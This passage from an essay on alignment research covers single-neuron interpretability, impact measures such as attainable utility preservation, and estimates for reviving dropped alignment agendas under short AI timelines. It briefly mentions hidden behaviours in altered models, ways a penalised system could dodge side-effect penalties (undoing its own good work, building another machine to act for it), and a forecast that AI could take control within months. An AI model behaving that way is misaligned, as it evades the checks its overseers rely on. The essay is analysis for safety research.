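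This is partly a change in the question. The older studies were right that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, and *Part 1* doesn't dispute that. Whether John the Ripper and John the Evangelist count as one concept depends on how "concept" is defined, and this neuron still wouldn't help someone looking for one that detects hacking.

The first independent test gave mixed results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token, or piece of a word, if prediction error is allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron could still have one clear job, so this doesn't refute Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, which has not yet been tested directly. But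 explaining one prediction of a large model means reading far more neurons than for a small one.

Single neurons have also had mixed success in safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in altered models.

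Researchers in 2023 had good reason to look beyond single neurons, because they could explain hardly any neurons with their best tools. But treating the matter as settled was a mistake even then, if Cammarata is right that the main example of a concept hidden by superposition was a single circuit that nobody had found again. Some researchers never stopped studying neurons. It is too early to call this a vindication, since the main papers are only weeks old and several come from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

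### Impact measures

Impact measures have had no comparable return. The usual example is a robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions only mention fetching a parcel. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing the world. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising a system for making situations unreachable that it could otherwise have reached. Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the system could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form, the system maximises

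task reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the other goals

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short route that breaks the vase and 8 for going around. It has three other goals, one of which is moving the vase. Breaking the vase lowers the value it could get from that goal from 6 to 0 and doesn't affect the other two, so the average change is 2. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 1, so the short route scores 9 and the robot breaks the vase. If λ is 2, the penalty is 4, so the short route scores 6 and the robot goes around.

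The method worked in small simulated worlds. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife, a game in which careless actions destroy patterns of living cells. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the system completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

Several problems remained. If the penalty is based on comparing the result with what would have happened had the system done nothing, the system can have a reason to undo its own good work. For example, it might cure a patient and then harm them to bring the world back to what it would have been. A system might also avoid the penalty by building another machine to act for it. And many useful jobs require large effects, so someone has to separate the wanted effects from the unwanted ones, which is much of the original problem.

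Language models also made the method harder to apply. A program can compare a game's exact state before and after an action, but no one can easily calculate how a paragraph of advice changes what a model could achieve later. By the time language models dominated the field, most alignment researchers were working on human feedback, interpretability and oversight.

The question of how to limit the damage an AI causes has become practical again now that AI agents edit files, send messages and spend money. Developers mostly rely on restricted permissions, isolated test environments and human approval for risky steps. These precautions have the same aim as impact measures but work differently, and engineers used them long before anyone proposed an impact measure. Developers have so far not revived the impact measures themselves.

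These penalties might now be better tested in a computer system than in the open world. An agent working on a company's files leaves a record of everything it changed, and a program could check which later tasks had become impossible. If a penalty prevented more damage than ordinary permissions did, while leaving a similar amount of work unfinished, that would be evidence for the method itself.

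## Estimating the odds for a dropped alignment agenda

Nobody has measured how often dropped alignment agendas return, so anyone deciding whether to revive one has to start from a rough base rate and adjust it for what they know about that agenda.

### Which cases to compare it with

| Reference class | Apparent rate of return | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Neglected papers** | About 1 in 800 after five years of neglect | Probably too low, because most of these papers never had a research community behind them |
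| **Large scientific programmes** | 3 out of 3, for neural networks, continental drift and Bayesian statistics | Much too high, because these programmes are famous partly for having returned |
| **Earlier alignment ideas** | Unknown | There are few cases, most are recent, and researchers disagree about which ones count |

The large programmes are also a poor guide to how long a dropped idea remains testable. Geologists could test Wegener's claim fifty years later on the same continents. An alignment agenda usually concerns a particular kind of AI system, which may go out of use before anyone returns to the agenda. New systems can also help a dropped agenda, as language models did by supplying the model of human behaviour that quantilisers needed.

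Earlier alignment ideas are the best of the three classes because they share this feature, but they are hard to count. The LessWrong list of abandoned ideas included CIRL and safe optimisers, yet Arb Research has entries for current work on both. One entry covers how AI assistants learn what people want, and lists three of CIRL's four inventors. Another covers systems that settle for a good enough result instead of the best one. A researcher could reasonably record CIRL as dropped, returned or never dropped.

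The cases aren't independent either, because language models changed the prospects of nearly every earlier idea at once. A dozen ideas therefore provide less evidence than a dozen separate trials would.

### A small-sample estimate

Suppose a researcher lists 12 dropped agendas and finds that two have returned. (These counts are invented.) With a flat prior on the share that return, the average of the posterior is

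(2 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 21%

For *r* returns among *n* agendas, the formula is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). There is a 95 per cent probability that the true share is between about 5 and 45 per cent. Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 5–45% |
| Both returns were only partial, and the researcher counts only full ones | 7% | 0.2–25% |
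| The cases overlap so much that they are worth only six, with one return | 25% | 4–58% |
| The prior has an average of 5% and as much weight as 20 cases | 9% | 2–21% |

Changing the verdict on one agenda moves the first average by seven percentage points, so the researcher should spend more time checking the two returns than refining the formula.

The ten other agendas count as failures in all these figures, although some have had little time to return. Researchers who dropped an agenda in 2024 have had only two years to change their minds. Estimating the rate of return per year partly corrects for this. Suppose the 12 agendas have spent a total of 60 years out of favour, counting each one only until it returned. Two returns in 60 years is a rate of about 3.3 per cent a year. At that rate, 64 per cent of dropped agendas would return within 30 years, about three times the simple estimate.

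That rate is probably too high, because the easiest ideas to revive tend to return first and some of the others are wrong. A more cautious guess is 2 per cent a year.

### The deadline

Geology lost little by accepting continental drift fifty years late, but an alignment method has to be ready before people build the systems it is meant to make safe. At 2 per cent a year, a dropped agenda has about a 10 per cent chance of returning within five years and about a 45 per cent chance within 30. If the method then needs two years of development, the agenda must return within three years for the method to be ready within five, and the chance of that is about 6 per cent.

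In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it likely that in 2027 an AI company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If they are right, there may be only about a year left to revive a dropped agenda.

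Their forecasts have changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected automated researchers soonest gave them only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

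Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate, by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google, the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on task length alone, but a weaker objection to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which also used internal evidence.

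A funder doesn't have to choose one deadline. With invented probabilities for three of them, and a 2 per cent yearly chance of return, the calculation is:

| Time left | Probability | Chance of a return in time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 30% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| 30 years | 20% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| **Total** | | | **13%** |

The longest deadline has the lowest probability but accounts for 70 per cent of the total. Preserving a typical dropped agenda is therefore mostly a bet that plenty of time is left. If only a year is left, the agendas worth reviving are those researchers could use almost immediately.

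### Evidence about the agenda itself

The base rate matters less once we know why researchers stopped working on an agenda. A sound refutation of the agenda's main claim should lower the estimate a lot. A proof against one design, like those in *Perceptrons*, should lower it much less, and a loss of staff or money should hardly lower it at all.

The most encouraging evidence is that a specific obstacle is gone. This is easy to check if the original researchers wrote down what stopped them. If they recorded only that progress had slowed, a reviewer must first work out what the obstacle was.

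An agenda's assumptions also have to fit the systems that companies now build. Some of these assumptions are easy to find because Arb Research summarises how supporters expect each line of work to help. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and choice, shows that an agenda can continue after one of its assumptions fails. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, recounts that MIRI and Paul Christiano seemed to value an understanding of intelligence mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. Companies instead built powerful systems from neural networks without any fundamentally new understanding. The essay supports using agent foundations to align those networks. This new purpose keeps the agenda's question and much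 of its method, but supporters still have to show that the theory applies to neural networks.

A funder can combine such evidence using odds. A 21 per cent chance is odds of 3 to 11. Suppose the original obstacle has gone, and that this is four times as common among agendas that later return as among those that don't. The odds become 12 to 11, or 52 per cent. Now suppose today's systems also violate a central assumption, and that this is a fifth as common among agendas that return as among those that don't. The odds fall to 12 to 55, or 18 per cent. Both factors are guesses, and multiplying them is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. They might not be, since the arrival of language models could have both removed the obstacle and broken the assumption.

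### Whether AI agents make archives enough

A standing group becomes less valuable if AI research agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little help, can rebuild its practical skills from an archive.

AI systems can already do some of the work of retesting a dropped agenda. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Rerunning an old experiment on a new model is often such a task, if the archive includes working code and clear instructions.

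OpenAI published a second report in November. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Agents would therefore help more with an agenda that needs ordinary experiments than with one that needs new software for running large models.

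Agents could greatly reduce the amount worth spending on upkeep. In the earlier example, keeping a group ready saved five years, which justified spending one researcher's salary a year. If agents could rebuild the missing skills in two months, the group would save only those two months, and the break-even cost would fall to a thirtieth of a salary. For a researcher who costs $200,000 a year, that is about $6,700 a year, enough to maintain an archive and pay for about a week of expert review, but not to keep a group.

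Retrying an idea is also fairly cheap. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Ten working days at that rate would cost about $6,000, and someone would also need to spend time supervising the agents.

Agents don't lower the cost of every part of research, however. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic may have required about ten times as much research labour, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple version of Cotra's model, where labour and computing power matter equally, ten times the labour with the same computing power produces only about 3.2 (√10) times as much research. Cheap labour would therefore help a mostly theoretical agenda more than one that involves training large models.

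In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that a shortage of computing power has not prevented the speed-up so far, but thinks it could limit progress later.

Faster research doesn't necessarily improve an agenda's chance of returning in time. If AI doubles the yearly chance of a return but halves the time left, the two effects cancel. The overall chance rises only if AI speeds up alignment research more than the work that brings the deadline closer, and it falls if companies use their agents mainly to build more capable models.

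If agents can use an archive this well, archiving is the better choice for most dropped agendas. The exception is an agenda whose main obstacle is already gone. A funder should pay people to work on that agenda now, because with only a year left, two months of rebuilding would use up a sixth of the time.

### Judgement about what to revive

Even when experiments are cheap, funders have to judge which ideas deserve them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

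Training may not fix this quickly. Developers can reward a model for correct code because a program can check it, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* summarises a common argument that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, so people can judge the idea only by its results over time. The histories of continental drift and neural networks support this.

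People also still make most of these decisions. In its September report, OpenAI found that high-level planning was a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for broad directions but typically supplied the specific research question themselves. These findings show what people delegate, which may be less than models can do, so METR's direct test is better evidence.

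If expert judgement stays scarce, cheaper tests soon stop helping. Suppose agents retest 100 dropped ideas, of which five are good. Four of the good ideas pass, but so do 19 of the 95 bad ones. Experts then have to examine 23 ideas to find the four good ones. If they have time for only ten, they will find about two. Testing another 100 ideas would only lengthen the queue. A more accurate test that let through five bad ideas instead of 19 would leave nine to examine, so the experts could find all four good ones.

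Judgement may not stay scarce for long. Lifland and colleagues expect AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments and directions, to keep improving, and their forecast depends partly on that improvement. But an AI that could reliably choose which alignment agenda to revive would probably also be good at choosing how to make AI more capable, so its help might arrive at about the same time as the systems that researchers need to align.

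### The argument over funding neglected work

Arb Research describes one organised attempt to find overlooked ideas, in which the company AE Studio and others look for neglected alignment methods and build prototypes of them, without committing to one agenda. They favour methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a system both safer and more capable. Companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods.

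*What just happened?* argues that money, prestige and closeness to power influenced which arguments alignment researchers accepted. If so, an agenda's popularity is weaker evidence of its merit than it seems, and some neglected agendas may have lost support for reasons unrelated to their quality.

The same essay gives two reasons for caution. First, the future could go so many ways that researchers can easily imagine one in which their own work matters, and this is just as true of people who support neglected agendas. Second, the essay argues that work on learning from human feedback, which researchers justified as alignment, helped produce ChatGPT and sped up the whole industry. Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks it was not very important to ChatGPT. If the essay is right, a method with a negative alignment tax could make each system safer but bring the deadline closer, and funders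 should count that against it.

Others want more time before anything else. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A pause would also help dropped agendas. If an agenda has a 2 per cent chance of returning each year, extending a one-year deadline by ten years would raise its chance of returning in time from 2 to 20 per cent, provided someone worked on it during those years.
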